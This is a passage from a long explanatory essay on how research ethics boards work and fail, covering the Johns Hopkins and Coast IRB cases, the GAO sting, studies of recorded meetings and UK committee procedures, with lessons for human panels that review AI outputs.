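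Boards can check an application without treating the applicant as a criminal, because applications can contain honest mistakes. Nobody has shown, for example, that the Hopkins researchers lied about hexamethonium. Looking up an FDA clearance protects patients from mistakes as well as fraud.

Coast changed its tone within days and promised twelve reforms, as Applied Clinical Trials' *Coast IRB Heeds Call of Congress and Pledges Comprehensive Reforms* (2009) reports. ProPublica's *Reports Show Weaknesses in Oversight of Clinical Trials* quotes Coast's admission that it had been mistaken to feel well protected by its members' professional credentials.

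### What seven votes added

The two cases do not quite show that extra reviewers are useless in AI oversight if none of them checks the facts, but they support a similar conclusion.

In both cases, at least one person wrote down a good question, and the board approved the study without getting an answer. The boards already had enough people to notice a possible problem, but they had no rule that an unanswered question stops the vote.

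Suppose each of seven members reads a protocol alone and has a 30% chance of noticing a dangerous flaw. The chance that at least one of them notices is 92%, but the chance that a majority of four or more do is only 13%, so if the members vote without talking, the study will usually pass. Discussion lets a member who noticed the flaw persuade the others, so a block vote loses most of the benefit of having seven readers. If six of them trust the seventh, the board's chance of noticing falls to 30%.

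Suppose an AI system recommends a blood thinner for a hospital patient, with a summary of her records that leaves out a stomach bleed from four years ago. Three doctors read the summary and approve, and all three miss the bleed. Adding a fourth doctor who reads the same summary won't help, but having one doctor read the original record probably would.

Three habits would have helped at Hopkins or Coast, and they carry over to AI fairly directly:

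- Somebody in particular has to check the few facts on which the decision depends, using a source other than the applicant or the AI system.
- A written question holds the case until somebody answers it.
- Missing evidence counts against approval, as it did at Fox and Argus.

*Focus of findings lost in media spotlight* drew the first of these lessons from Roche's death and suggested that boards search the databases themselves. All three habits take time, so an organization with thousands of AI outputs a day could apply them only to the risky categories.

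We should be careful about generalizing from two disasters, though. Investigators looked closely at Hopkins because someone had died there. The university replied that Roche was the only person to have died among the tens of thousands who had taken part in its research. Other boards may have voted on studies in batches for years without anyone being hurt, either because their subcommittees were good or because most studies are safe whoever reviews them.

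### Who pays the board

In five years Coast approved all 356 protocols it received, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Human research subjects protection*, a critical account of the hearing. Other coverage counted a single rejection. A high approval rate is weak evidence of lax review by itself, because a board that insists on changes until a study is acceptable will rarely have to refuse one. The changes Coast requested are more informative, and for the gel it asked for simpler wording.

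Commercial boards charge companies for reviews, and the companies choose which board to use. A board can collect the same fee whether it approves or rejects a study. GAO paid the two boards that rejected its proposal, while Coast, which approved it, never charged GAO's credit card. The pressure to approve comes from repeat business. Suppose a board earns $2,000 per review and one client sends it 50 studies a year. If a rejection drives that client to an easier board, the first board loses $100,000 a year. A careless approval costs it nothing unless somebody gets hurt and an investigator traces the harm back to the review.

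Coast advertised as if its clients wanted speed. It promised a 48-hour turnaround, which Dueber said referred only to its staff's paperwork, and sent out a coupon for a free first review, inviting researchers to "coast through" their next study.

To test demand for this kind of review, GAO also set up a fake board, whose president was a three-legged dog named Trooper, and advertised "Fast Approval!" Five real companies inquired, and a sixth sent in materials for a trial involving invasive surgery. Stupak said a research coordinator cited the low price and quick turnaround as reasons for picking the board.

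The industry has a good reply to this criticism. The other two boards in GAO's test also depended on fees, and both refused to approve the study. Hopkins, which didn't sell reviews, had a worse outcome than Coast. A university has its own reasons to approve research, such as grants and staff careers, and its board members may have to turn down a colleague they see every week. A commercial board also has a strong reason to protect its reputation, because drug companies don't want their trials to depend on approval from a discredited board.

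Coast's closure partly supports this. *FDA briefly suspends IRB's ability to do expedited reviews* describes how the FDA had already disciplined the company for letting an inexperienced new member approve an advertisement under expedited review. Coast stayed in business after that. After the hearing, FDA's *Questions and Answers on Coast IRB April 14, 2009 Warning Letter* (2009) announced that Coast had agreed to accept no new FDA-regulated studies and allow no new subjects into existing ones. Several prominent customers then left, according to a post on the blog of PRIM&R, an association for people who work in research ethics, and the owners closed the company. CenterWatch's *Coast IRB to Close in Wake of GAO Investigation* reported that Coast had about 300 active trials to hand over to other boards.

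Customers punished Coast, but only after investigators had exposed it as a bad board. Until then, they had no good way to tell whether a fast board was careful or careless, and Coast's record of approvals may even have attracted them. A company choosing an outside firm to review its AI system faces the same temptation to pick one that readily approves what it reviews.

### Few inspections, and no measure of protection

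Federal agencies could supply the information that customers lack, but in 2009 they didn't. HHS registered GAO's fake board online, with no human contact, and then accepted it as the reviewer for GAO's fake device company. Three employees were handling about 300 board registrations and 300 applications like the device company's each month. HHS officials told GAO that they didn't check whether the information submitted was true and wouldn't consider it worthwhile even with more staff. Yet one of the boards that rejected the gel said that the company's HHS number had made it look credible. OHRP later added notices to its website saying that registration doesn't mean it has judged a board competent.

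Independent boards, which have no ties to the organizations that run or sponsor research, have since taken on a much larger share of reviews. According to GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), they reviewed 25% of research on certain experimental drugs in 2012 and 48% in 2021. There are now fewer of them because private equity firms have invested in the industry and boards have merged. Federal policy may give them more work. Since 2020, HHS has required a single board to review most of the research it supports at more than one institution. This avoids the disagreements between boards described earlier, but a mistake by the single board affects every hospital in the trial.

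About 1,800 organizations run the country's 2,300 or so boards. The FDA averaged 133 inspections a year between 2010 and 2021, and OHRP aims for three or four routine ones a year. At those rates, inspecting every organization once would take the FDA about 14 years and OHRP at least 450. Both agencies consider how much research a board reviews, so the largest boards are probably inspected more often. But neither agency had worked out how many inspections would be enough.

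More inspections would not show how well boards protect people, because inspectors check whether boards follow the regulations. No validated measure of that protection exists, and GAO found that neither agency had assessed it. HHS agreed with all of GAO's recommendations, which include assessing risk each year to decide how many boards to inspect and looking for ways to measure effectiveness.

When an IRB refuses a study, nobody finds out whether it would have hurt anyone. When an approved study goes well, it might have gone just as well without a review. The cleanest experiment would compare reviewed studies with similar ones that skipped review, but this would be illegal for most of the research that matters. So after half a century of mandatory review, the procedure is well documented, but there is little direct evidence of how much harm it prevents. Anyone who copies it for AI will start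 with the same lack of evidence, but will have a better chance of collecting some, because an AI system's decisions are numerous and often easy to repeat.

### Planted cases as an audit

GAO's test with the gel suggests one way to start checking the people who oversee an organization's AI. The organization can mix outputs it knows to be wrong with real ones and count how many of the wrong ones the reviewers stop. Because it knows the right answers in advance, it doesn't have to wait for someone to get hurt to discover that reviewers are missing errors.

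The hospital could test the nurse who checks the blood-pressure chatbot's answers about doses by adding invented patients to her queue, including one with very low blood pressure whom the chatbot tells to take a double dose. If she approves that answer, the software records her approval but doesn't send the answer to anyone. The log should also show whether she opened the patient's record first. GAO learned a lot from Coast's minutes because they showed which false statement the board had relied on.

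A handful of planted cases won't reveal much about how often reviewers fail. Even if GAO had picked its boards at random, one approval out of three would be consistent with a failure rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. Kutz told the hearing that he couldn't say whether he had found isolated cases or "the tip of the iceberg". If the nurse stops 18 dangerous answers out of 20, her true rate of stopping them could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. She would have to stop about 60 in a row before the hospital could be fairly confident that she misses fewer than one in twenty.

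The design of the planted cases matters as much as their number. GAO's file tested both whether a board would recognize a risky product and whether it would verify a claim of FDA clearance. Coast failed on both, but a board that failed on only one might have voted the same way. GAO would have learned more from separate versions, such as a risky gel with no claim of clearance and a harmless one with a forged licence. GAO also sent out no sound protocol for comparison, so a board that rejects everything would have gotten a perfect score. A nurse who blocks every answer the chatbot gives would do equally well on a similar test, so the planted cases have to include good answers that she ought to let through.

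The test may also change how reviewers behave. If one answer in 20 is a planted error and only one real answer in 1,000 is dangerous, the nurse sees about fifty times as many dangerous answers as she otherwise would, and she'll probably stay more alert. That is a good reason to keep planting errors, but it also means her score is weak evidence of how well she would do if the hospital stopped.

Dueber's complaint about deception has some merit. Reviewers who discover a secret test may feel that their employer is trying to trap them. The hospital can tell the nurse that some cases will be invented, but not which ones, and can use her mistakes to improve the checks before it counts any against her. It should also warn outside authorities about the test. Kutz said that after Coast reported the fake device company, an FDA investigator went to federal prosecutors about charging that company.

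The most serious limit is that testers can plant only the errors they can think of. Before Roche's death, someone testing the Hopkins board would have been much more likely to invent a study of a well-known poison than one of hexamethonium, whose dangers the researcher, the subcommittee and the full board had all missed. An AI system can also give wrong answers that look right to both the nurse and whoever writes the test cases. To find those, the hospital would have to follow real patients whose answers the nurse had approved and look for falls, strokes and emergency visits.

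## Recorded board meetings: what members discuss and who speaks

A full-board review takes a dozen or more people, while one person can do an expedited review. The usual justification is that a group discussing a study will notice problems that one reader would miss. We can't tell from the Johns Hopkins and Coast cases whether that is true of boards in general, because one board came under scrutiny after a death and the other through a sting. Recording ordinary meetings and studying what the members talk about is more informative.

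In *How closely do institutional review boards follow the common rule*, Lidz, Appelbaum and colleagues (2012) studied recordings of 20 meetings at 10 leading US academic medical centres, covering 104 protocol reviews between November 2006 and July 2009. The researchers first read each application and noted which conditions for approval were relevant to the study but not adequately addressed in the application. They then checked whether anyone at the meeting raised those conditions. Simply counting how often members mentioned each condition would have been unfair to boards whose applicants had already addressed it in writing.

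| Condition | Applications with a gap | Gaps nobody mentioned | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimizing risks | 82 | 17 | 21% |
| Weighing risks against benefits | 91 | 52 | 57% |
| Equitable selection of subjects | 52 | 31 | 60% |
| Monitoring data for safety | 59 | 32 | 54% |
| Privacy and confidentiality | 52 | 13 | 25% |
| Protecting vulnerable subjects | 55 | 7 | 13% |

The boards did not discuss 152 of 391 gaps, or about three for every two protocols. But members discussed consent in 102 of the 104 reviews, and in 92 they asked questions about it or wanted changes.

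These numbers depend on what the coders counted as adequate. By their standard, 91 of 104 applications failed to weigh risks against benefits properly. Either researchers at leading medical centres write many poor applications or the standard was high, and if it was high, some of the boards' silences were harmless. Members may all see that a single blood test carries a trivial risk and move on without discussing it, but a listener can't tell from a recording whether they considered the risk. The percentages are also less precise than 104 reviews would suggest, because the reviews come from only 20 meetings and a chair who skips a topic in one review may skip it for the rest of the meeting.

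In *Recordings of IRB meetings show gaps in discussions*, Lidz calls the boards' discussions thoughtful and serious but adds, "They just sometimes don't cover everything." He suggests that staff could check privacy protections against a carefully designed list, leaving members more time for safety and risk. A chair could also take a minute or two before each vote to run through the conditions, although a board can tick boxes without thinking about them.

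Consent probably gets so much attention because the form is the one document that every member can read and improve. Coast's board, too, spent most of its effort on the form's reading level. *An Observational Descriptive Study of IRB Decision Making*, a 2009 poster by Lidz, Candilis and colleagues with early results from the same project, reported that committees focused mostly on minimizing risk and on the quality of the research, and spent less time than expected on rewording consent forms. These early results are compatible with the project's later ones if consent came up in nearly every review but didn't take long.

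### Who does the talking

Boards commonly assign each protocol to a primary reviewer, a member who reads the whole file and presents it to the others. *Tips for Preparing an IRB Member review* (2025), written for boards at the US National Institutes of Health, allows three to five minutes for presenting a straightforward study. The reviewer has to finish by recommending a decision. The University of Nebraska Medical Center requires at least a primary and a secondary reviewer for each new application, and usually adds a non-scientist.

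The other members may not have read much of the protocol. PRIM&R's *IRB review set-up* describes a debate about this among people who work with IRBs. One thought it unreasonable to expect every member to read a dense biomedical protocol from start to finish. Jeffrey Cooper, who was teaching the session, replied that a meeting has little point if the voting members haven't read the protocol. He would excuse them only from reading the longer supporting documents.

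*The Silent Majority* (Candilis, Lidz and colleagues, 2012) used recordings from eight of the 25 medical centres that receive the most NIH money. Chairs and primary reviewers contributed a lot to the discussions, while other members contributed little. The 2009 poster made the stronger claim that other members joined in "only under unusual circumstances". Some surveys find that boards average 15 or more members, and the federal minimum is five, so Candilis and colleagues suggest that smaller boards might work equally well.

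Counting who speaks can't prove that quiet members contribute little, because a member who speaks up once a year is still worth having if she stops a dangerous study. But if quiet members reliably caught what the reviewers missed, they would have spoken up more often. In the same project's recordings, more than half the gaps on risks and benefits went unaddressed even though the quiet members were present.

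A full board of fifteen therefore seems to work more like two or three readers and a chair. That is still better than expedited review, where often only one person reads the file. A large membership also gives staff more people to choose from when a heart study needs a cardiologist, a benefit that speaking time doesn't measure. An organization could get much of that benefit by drawing a small panel for each case from a large pool of reviewers.

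Even the assigned reviewers rely on other people's work. One told Lidz and colleagues that he depended on the board's oncologist to answer questions about drugs. Another said that the doctors on the board mostly accept the science of an NIH-funded protocol, because "a lot of really good minds have already looked at this". The doctors have better grounds for this than Coast had for believing in an FDA clearance, since NIH does review the science in grant applications. But that review may have focused on whether the research was worth funding, and the board still has to judge the risks to participants.

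### What lay members do

The regulations require at least one non-scientist on the board and in the quorum. In the recorded meetings, medically trained reviewers played a much larger part than community members.

Lay members' accounts vary. *Aligning clinical research ethics with community-engaged and participatory research* summarizes a study of 28 non-scientists on NIH's 14 boards, who said that they contributed actively and that others listened. At academic health centres, lay members said they felt ill prepared and not respected. Members of every kind were unsure what the non-scientists and outsiders were there to do. Klitzman, in *Institutional Review Board Community Members*, interviewed 46 people who run or sit on IRBs and left open the question of whom these members represent, "if anyone".

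Most of the NIH non-scientists thought their main job was to review the consent form, but boards almost never overlook consent. One reviewer in the Lidz interviews tries to read the form as a patient would, by imagining that someone has handed it to her mother.

A lay member could add more by taking charge of a topic that boards often overlook. Boards missed 60% of the gaps on equitable selection, and a person needs no medical training to ask why a risky study recruits only at a clinic for uninsured patients. Because members seem to speak more when they have an assignment, giving a lay member that question in advance would probably improve the discussion more than adding a second lay member without one. The National Academies have recommended reserving at least a quarter of seats for people with no tie to the institution, which means four on a board of 15, but without assignments those four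 might be as quiet as everyone else.

### Unanimous votes

The sociologist Laura Stark spent a year observing three IRBs, recorded most of their meetings and interviewed most of their members. Her book *Behind Closed Doors* (2012) combines those observations with a history of how the rules came about. In a blog post about the book, *The Curious Case of IRB Voting* (2012), she writes that members often arrived with serious disagreements about a protocol, discussed it politely, and then voted unanimously, which she thinks might surprise some critics of IRBs.

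Stark calls the grounds members give for their views "warrants", and members changed their minds according to whose warrants they trusted. One member might cite a fact, such as the failure rate in a recent article. Another might draw on personal experience, saying that her father wouldn't understand the form, and another on professional experience, describing how participants in his own research had reacted. Professional experience tended to be the most persuasive. This helps explain why lay members have less influence, because personal experience is often the only kind of warrant they can offer.

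Stark told Inside Higher Ed that she considers the agreement genuine. The sharpest dissent she witnessed was an abstention. The IRB company WCG is more suspicious of agreement in meetings. Its paper *The Science of Meetings* (2022) describes a "cascade effect", in which an influential member speaks first and argues forcefully for approval, and colleagues who had planned to vote against it go along. WCG supports this with research on other kinds of meetings and examples from IRBs, but doesn't count how often it happens.

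The best evidence on how discussion affects reviewers' judgments comes from panels that score grant applications. Pier and colleagues (2017) had different panels discuss the same pool of NIH applications and compared scores before and after. Discussion made scores more similar within each panel but increased the differences between panels.

An invented example shows how both can happen. Two panels of three people score the same application from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). The first panel starts with scores of 2, 4 and 6, and the second with 3, 4 and 5, so both average 4. In the first panel, the member who gave the 2 persuades the others, and the scores become 2, 2 and 3. In the second, the member who gave the 5 does so, and the scores become 5, 5 and 6. Each panel is now nearly unanimous, but their averages, which were equal before discussion, differ by three points.

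Although ethics review differs from grant scoring, members persuade one another in both, so a unanimous vote is weak evidence that another board would have reached the same decision. An organization that asks its AI reviewers to discuss a case until they agree will need another way to check whether they are right.

### Deciding by past cases

Boards also differ because they remember different cases. In *Victims in Our Own Minds*, Stark (2007) uses her own term, "local precedents", for the rules of thumb a board draws from its earlier decisions. The regulations use vague words such as "risk" and "benefit", and a board interprets them by looking at what it decided before. This keeps its decisions consistent over the years, even if a nearby board decides differently.

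Stark watched one board consider a researcher who needed to stretch the letter of the rules to recruit the right people. A psychologist on the board spoke up for her, partly because "she's very conscientious". The board let her go ahead, knowing it might have to apologize to the government later. Stark presents this as discretion used well, and it may have been. But a newcomer with the same proposal might have had nobody to vouch for her, and the Hopkins board also relied on a researcher it knew to be experienced.

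When boards don't know an applicant, they look for other signs that the researcher is careful. Members worried about spelling mistakes, for example, because someone who is careless in an application might also be careless with a dose. Correct spelling is much weaker evidence of care now that a language model can fix anyone's mistakes.

To compare boards, Stark gave 18 of them the same hypothetical proposal for a study of whether companies screen out former convicts differently depending on race. According to Inside Higher Ed, the 18 responses were "very different". The disagreements among the 14 boards and the 68 hospitals discussed earlier were mostly about which level of review a study needed, while Stark's comparison shows boards applying the regulations differently to the same proposal. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* counted 61 papers that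 assessed disagreement between boards, nearly a third of those reviewed.

Critics conclude from these results that review is arbitrary. Two people with the same illness can join the same study at different hospitals and get different protection, for reasons unrelated to either of them.

Stark replies that the decisions are idiosyncratic rather than wrong. A summary of a federal webinar, OHRP and FDA's *On Differing Approaches to Measuring and Ensuring IRB Effectiveness* (2024), records her argument that boards which disagree are often each fair and consistent when judged by their own history. Holly Taylor, a bioethicist at NIH who moderated, agreed that consistency is the wrong measure of effectiveness. Boards could all agree and be equally careless. Luke Gelinas, who chairs boards at the IRB company Advarra, proposed asking whether a board's findings were justified given the information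 it had, a test that two boards could both pass while disagreeing.

Giving a board the same protocol twice, a year or two apart, with the names and other surface details changed, would help to decide between these views. If local precedent explains the variation, the board should mostly reach the same decision again. If the decisions are arbitrary, its two decisions should differ about as often as those of two different boards. The large central boards, which review studies for many hospitals, provide a little evidence. The Association of Clinical Research Professionals' *Shining a Light on IRB Decisions* (2026) reports that some hold as many as 20 meetings a week, with different members at each. One expert it quotes expects every panel to reach slightly different conclusions. Panels of one organization presumably share policies and much of their history, so precedent can't explain all of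 those differences.

Disagreement between boards is more troubling on some questions than on others. If two boards disagree about whether a study fits an exempt category, at least one has probably misread the rule. But there may be no right answer about how much discomfort a piece of knowledge is worth, and a board that knows its patients may have reasons that a distant one lacks. Disagreement is harder to defend in many AI decisions. A welfare agency applies one law to every claimant, so two of its panels shouldn't reach different answers on the same facts just because they remember different cases.

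### Writing the precedents down

When precedents exist only in members' memories, whoever has served longest has a lot of power, and the board loses those precedents when that person leaves. Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues (2025), in *Chat-IRB*, attribute some of the variation in decisions to the lack of a searchable record of past ones. *Managing What You Can't Measure* makes a similar criticism and proposes that a board should treat similar issues alike over time, or justify the difference by the facts of the protocol or by a new ethical argument.

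Several groups have started on such records. *Enhancing Research Ethics Decision-Making* describes a "decision bank" that Sunnybrook, a Canadian hospital, built to file its board's decisions under themes such as consent, study design and privacy. In the United States, AEREO, a consortium founded in 2018 to find out whether IRBs work, is developing a system of precedent. *Steps toward a System of IRB Precedent* (Seykora, Coleman and colleagues, 2021) reports a pilot of ways to summarize decisions for later use. The next steps are to make the summaries searchable and then, if possible, to get institutions to share them, according to Holly Fernandez Lynch in Relias Media's *IRBs strive to improve consistency of study protocol decisions*. In England and Wales, the Confidentiality Advisory Group, which advises on the use of medical records without consent, already works from summaries of its cases.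 *Clarifying how to deploy the public interest criterion in consent waivers* recommends this practice to keep decisions consistent when members change.

For the blood-pressure chatbot, an entry might state that the board allowed reminders but required a nurse to check any advice about doses, because a double dose could cause a fall. Two years later, another researcher proposes a chatbot that advises diabetics on insulin. The board finds the entry and sees that the reason applies more strongly here, because a wrong dose of insulin can kill within hours. It might refuse to let the chatbot discuss doses at all. The old decision helps the board even though the board doesn't follow it, but only because the entry includes the reason.

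In the interview SPIRIT's *Chat-IRB*, Joel Seah, who co-wrote *Chat-IRB*, says he prefers the term "decision summary" to "precedent", which might make a board feel bound by its earlier decisions. He argues that boards, like judges, should be able to depart from an earlier decision for good reasons and disregard one they now consider mistaken. He wants boards to audit their summaries periodically for bias and to flag any biased ones they keep for the record. To tell whether a board is too cautious, he suggests a national database of anonymized summaries showing what other boards require for the same type of study, though he accepts that local circumstances can justify unusual caution.

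His caution is justified, because a bank of past decisions records what a board decided but not how the study turned out. If Hopkins had kept one in 2000, it would have contained many approvals that nobody had discussed, and a later board could have cited them. Adding injuries and complaints to each entry would help identify bad approvals, but most of them never hurt anyone and would still look sound.

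### Choices for a panel that oversees AI

A hospital might use software to recommend which patients get a place on a rehabilitation ward, and have a seven-member panel review each recommended refusal. The hospital would have to decide how the panel works, and the research on IRBs supports some choices better than others.

The hospital could have every member write down a provisional answer and a reason before seeing anyone else's. Brigham Young University's *Quick guide for reviews of research submissions* has IRB reviewers enter their comments at least 24 hours before the meeting, which also gives staff time to pass serious concerns to the researcher. The hospital would also need to hide the answers until everyone has finished. If five people are each right 70% of the time and judge independently, a majority of them is right about 84% of the time, but if four of them follow the first speaker,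 the panel is right only 70% of the time. The members should still talk afterwards, so that someone who noticed what the others missed can persuade them. The grant experiment gives indirect support for writing first, by showing how much discussion can change a panel's judgments. It did not test whether writing first leads to better decisions, and nobody seems to have tested that on an IRB.

The use of assigned reviewers is well documented, but the recordings show only that they do most of the talking, not whether decisions improve as a result. The hospital could make one clinician responsible for reading the original record, as in the blood-thinner example. It could also have the reviewer present the facts but hold her recommendation until the others have spoken. NIH reviewers end their presentations with a recommendation, so their colleagues hear it before they discuss the case.

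The case for lay members rests more on fairness than on data. Patients have an interest in who decides about them, whatever the effect on accuracy. It is unknown whether lay members also improve decisions, and the mixed reports from IRBs suggest that they achieve little without a specific task. The hospital could make one lay member responsible for asking whether the software disadvantages patients who live alone or speak little English.

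The practical argument for recording reasons is that nobody can check the other choices without them. With a list of the criteria and a record of each discussion, the hospital could repeat the Lidz study on its own panel and count how often members failed to discuss a relevant criterion. Rosenfeld recommends using minutes or recordings to see who isn't speaking, and regularly asking members whether they feel heard.

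Access to past decisions could plausibly help panels, but this is unproven. Sunnybrook's example shows that a hospital can build a bank of past decisions, but not that the bank makes patients safer. A past case can also sway a panel, as a forceful first speaker can, so members should write their provisional answers before looking up old decisions.

IRB researchers have yet to do most of this work. AEREO's *Current Projects* lists a study of the problems that IRBs catch and an effort to measure the quality of deliberation as future work. Researchers also have trouble getting access to boards. Six boards turned Stark down before three agreed, and she thinks those three were unusually open. *When IRBs Say No to Participating in Research about Single IRBs* (Klitzman, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2020) reports that, among boards that review for many sites, the four largest commercial ones declined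 to take part in a study. The recordings therefore come mostly from willing boards at leading universities, and may well give too favorable a picture of other boards.

A hospital can study its own panel without asking another board for access. It could have members write down their views before discussion in a random half of cases, and send some cases to two panels without telling either about the other. If the two panels disagree on 20 of 100 shared cases, and each case has a right answer, then at least 20 of their 200 decisions were wrong. The number could be much higher, since both panels can make the same mistake.

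## The UK's research ethics committees: light review and fast review

The UK's Health Research Authority (HRA) has sent the same application to as many as 20 research ethics committees to see how much they agree. It can do so because a national service decides which committee reviews which study. The service also offers researchers two shortcuts, one in which fewer people review the study and one in which a committee reviews it sooner.

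### A national service with unpaid members

Under the UK Health Departments' *UK Research Ethics Committee (REC) Policy Document* (2026), in force since 28 April, public bodies in the four UK nations set up the committees and appoint their members. In England, the HRA does this. Members are volunteers, and a committee may not charge for a review that the rules require, so, unlike Coast, it loses no income by refusing a study. One committee's opinion normally covers the whole UK, however many hospitals take part.

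A meeting needs at least five members, including the chair and one lay member (someone who isn't professionally involved in research). A committee of 15 can therefore meet with five people, while a US board of that size would need eight. Members serve five-year terms and can stay on the same committee for up to ten years.

The Health Research Authority's *Annual report Research Ethics Committees (RECs) England* lists 883 members on 64 committees at the end of March 2024. Just over half were lay members, but the HRA counted retired nurses and people who manage clinical research as lay. About a quarter of all members had never worked in health care or research.

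A committee has 30 days to give its first answer, and another 10 once it receives any further information it asked for. It can give a favourable opinion, a favourable opinion with conditions, or an unfavourable one.

The UK Health Departments tell committees to take applications on trust and not to investigate whether they are true. Committees also leave the quality of the science to the study's sponsor and its expert reviewers, and much of the safety of drug trials to the medicines regulator. This division of labour is sensible if somebody else does check. But a UK committee that received an application to test GAO's invented gel would have no duty to look up the gel's clearance, and if the false claim of clearance kept the application away from the regulator, it isn't obvious who would notice.

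### Proportionate review

Suppose the doctor with the blood-pressure chatbot worked in Manchester. Her study might qualify for proportionate review, the UK's lighter track, for research with no "material ethical issues". She would start with a short questionnaire that shows which track a study needs. According to its *Proportionate Review toolkit*, the Health Research Authority recommended the questionnaire because applicants had been sending in studies that didn't qualify, and transferring those to a full meeting caused delays.

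Some studies need a full meeting regardless of the applicant's view. An older checklist, the *No Material Ethical Issues Tool*, lists drug trials, research on adults who lack the capacity to consent, prison research and tests of medical devices that don't yet have a safety mark. If the doctor's chatbot advised patients on doses, it would probably count as a medical device, so she would need a full meeting. The checklist also includes every study funded by HHS, although HHS lets a single reviewer approve many such studies.

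The reminder-only version could go to a sub-committee. According to the Health Research Authority, the sub-committee consists of experienced expert and lay members and works by email, by phone or in a meeting. The UK Health Departments' Research Ethics Service's *Standard Operating Procedures for Research Ethics Committees* (2025) required a quorum of three members, each with at least six months' service, including the chair or a deputy. A new edition replaced these procedures in April 2026, but the Health Research Authority's *The approvals process for non-CTIMPs* describes the process and timelines for proportionate review as unchanged.

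One of the three members acts as lead reviewer and can ask the doctor for missing details before the others decide. If the study doesn't fit the criteria, or raises a significant issue that needs wider discussion, the sub-committee gives "no opinion" and staff book the next suitable full meeting, which may be another committee's. The sub-committee can't put the study on hold while it consults an outside expert. A study with an ethical problem hard enough to need one belongs at a full meeting.

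| | US expedited review | UK proportionate review |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | On the HHS list and no more than minimal risk | No material ethical issues |
| Fewest reviewers | One | Three |
| Who they are | The chair, or experienced members the chair picks | Members with six months' service, including the chair or a deputy |
| Power to refuse | None | Only if the application is too poor to benefit from a full meeting |
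| Cases to refer upward | Studies above minimal risk, and any the reviewer won't approve | Studies outside the criteria or with significant ethical issues |

The two tests only partly overlap. A study that enrolled people without asking them might carry very little risk but would still raise an obvious ethical issue.

In both countries, only a full committee can refuse a competent application on ethical grounds. On refusals, the UK differs only in letting a sub-committee reject an application so badly prepared that a full meeting would waste everyone's time. This saves the full committee some work, but it depends on the sub-committee's three members distinguishing a bad application from a bad study. They could refuse a proposal for poor quality when they merely dislike it, so an organization that copied this rule for AI would need to check a sample of such refusals.

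### A full committee within days

In the UK, unlike in the US, "expedited" review means faster review, for example in a public health emergency. The UK also has a fast-track scheme. The Health Research Authority's *Fast-track research ethics review pilot* describes it as open to international drug trials and to phase I trials, which are often the first to test a drug in people. These trials are among the riskiest studies a committee reviews, and none would qualify for proportionate review.

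The scheme saves time by shortening the wait for a committee meeting. A committee that meets ten times a year meets about every five weeks, so an application to it would wait two and a half weeks on average. The HRA lists 21 committees that take fast-track studies. If each meets ten times a year, there are about four meetings a week, and a researcher can reserve a place at one before finishing her application, which she submits seven days ahead of the meeting. The members don't have to discuss it any faster, although they may have less time to read it.

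The University of Oxford used the scheme for a trial of a vaccine against a new variant of Ebola virus. According to the Health Research Authority's *HRA Latest* (2026), the researchers applied on 24 June 2026 and the London Brent committee reviewed the application five days later. The final opinion followed on 13 July, 19 days after the application and 14 days after the review. The HRA doesn't explain the 14-day gap, but the usual reason would be that the committee had questions and the researchers needed time to answer them.

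London Brent is an existing committee on the fast-track list, not one the HRA created for Ebola. Five days is less than the scheme's normal seven, so somebody must have relaxed the deadline or used the separate emergency route, which can take as little as 48 hours. The HRA's announcement doesn't give the attendance or specify whether the committee was already due to meet that day. A full committee probably did the review, since drug trials normally need one. However, national policy lets sub-committees exercise any of a committee's functions if its procedures allow, so the announcement alone doesn't rule out a sub-committee review.

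### Volumes and times

Figures for England in 2023–24 compare the review routes. The Health Research Authority also has a two-person committee that checks standard recruitment material, such as advertisements, for phase I trials.

| Route | Reviewers | Applications | Median days to final opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full meeting | Full committee | 2,445 | 30 |
| Fast-track | Full committee, booked ahead | 179 | 26 |
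| Proportionate review | Sub-committee | 790 | 21 |
| Phase I recruitment material | Two members | 109 | 3 |

Drug trials at full meetings took a median of 33 days, so the fast track saved about a week without reducing the number of reviewers. It took only five days longer than proportionate review, which handles much simpler studies. The comparison is rough, because companies that choose the fast track may also prepare better applications and answer questions sooner.

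Across the UK, research ethics committees gave 3,990 final opinions in 2025, 3.1% more than in 2024, according to the Health Research Authority's *Research applications in the UK reviewed faster than ever in 2025* (2026). The median time was 29 days for commercial studies, 28 for non-commercial ones and 20 for proportionate review. Committees also reviewed 7,727 substantial amendments, nearly two for every new study, in a median of 19 days.

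Researchers usually wait much longer than this because most studies in the health services of England and Wales also need a check of their legal and practical arrangements. With that check included, the median wait was 73 days for commercial studies and 70 for non-commercial ones, and even proportionate review took 45. A second committee caused similar delays at the VA hospitals.

The times for ethics review may also leave out some of the waiting. Under the 2025 procedures, the clock could stop while a full committee waited for a researcher to answer its questions. The HRA is changing its reports to show more of what applicants experience, and has warned that total times may look longer for a while. Until the reports change, comparing these medians with the American ones is risky.

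The volume of light review depends partly on policy. Proportionate reviews fell from 1,738 in 2018 to 832 in 2022, according to the Health Research Authority's *Proportionate Review*. In 2024 the HRA adjusted its screening so that fewer applications went to full meetings, and in 2025 proportionate reviews rose by 12.3%. Members liked the shorter meetings. That is a legitimate reason to change a threshold, since tired volunteers miss things, but it is unrelated to whether the studies had become safer. The HRA could check the safety of the studies it moved to light review by having a full committee reread a sample of them.

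### One application, many committees

The HRA's Shared Ethical Debate exercises began in 2008. In each one, staff sent the same real application to several committees and compared the minutes. Trace and Kolstoe (2017), in *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*, analysed two of these exercises and a third test, in which the researchers running a real trial submitted it to 12 committees that didn't know they were being compared.

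| Study | Committees | Outcome | Themes raised by at least half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese herbal medicine for urinary infections | 15 | 9 asked for more, 6 refused | 8 of 130 |
| Boxes for babies to sleep in beside their parents | 20 | 15 asked for more, 5 refused | 14 of 87 |
| Feeding premature babies around blood transfusions | 12 | 9 finally approved, 3 refused | 7 themes |

On average, only about a quarter to a third of the themes a committee raised were also raised by most of the others. Many themes were minor, such as the wording of an information sheet, and committees can reasonably differ over which minor points to mention. The refusals matter more, and Trace and Kolstoe found no clear reason in the minutes why similar discussions of the herbal medicine trial had ended in different opinions.

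In the two HRA exercises, committees knew the application was a test and couldn't question the researchers. Some refusals might have become approvals after a conversation. The trial with premature babies is better evidence, because the researchers attended six meetings, offered to answer questions by phone at the others and replied to written questions. They planned to enrol babies unless the parents opted out. All three committees that refused considered this kind of consent ethically invalid, and the other nine eventually accepted it.

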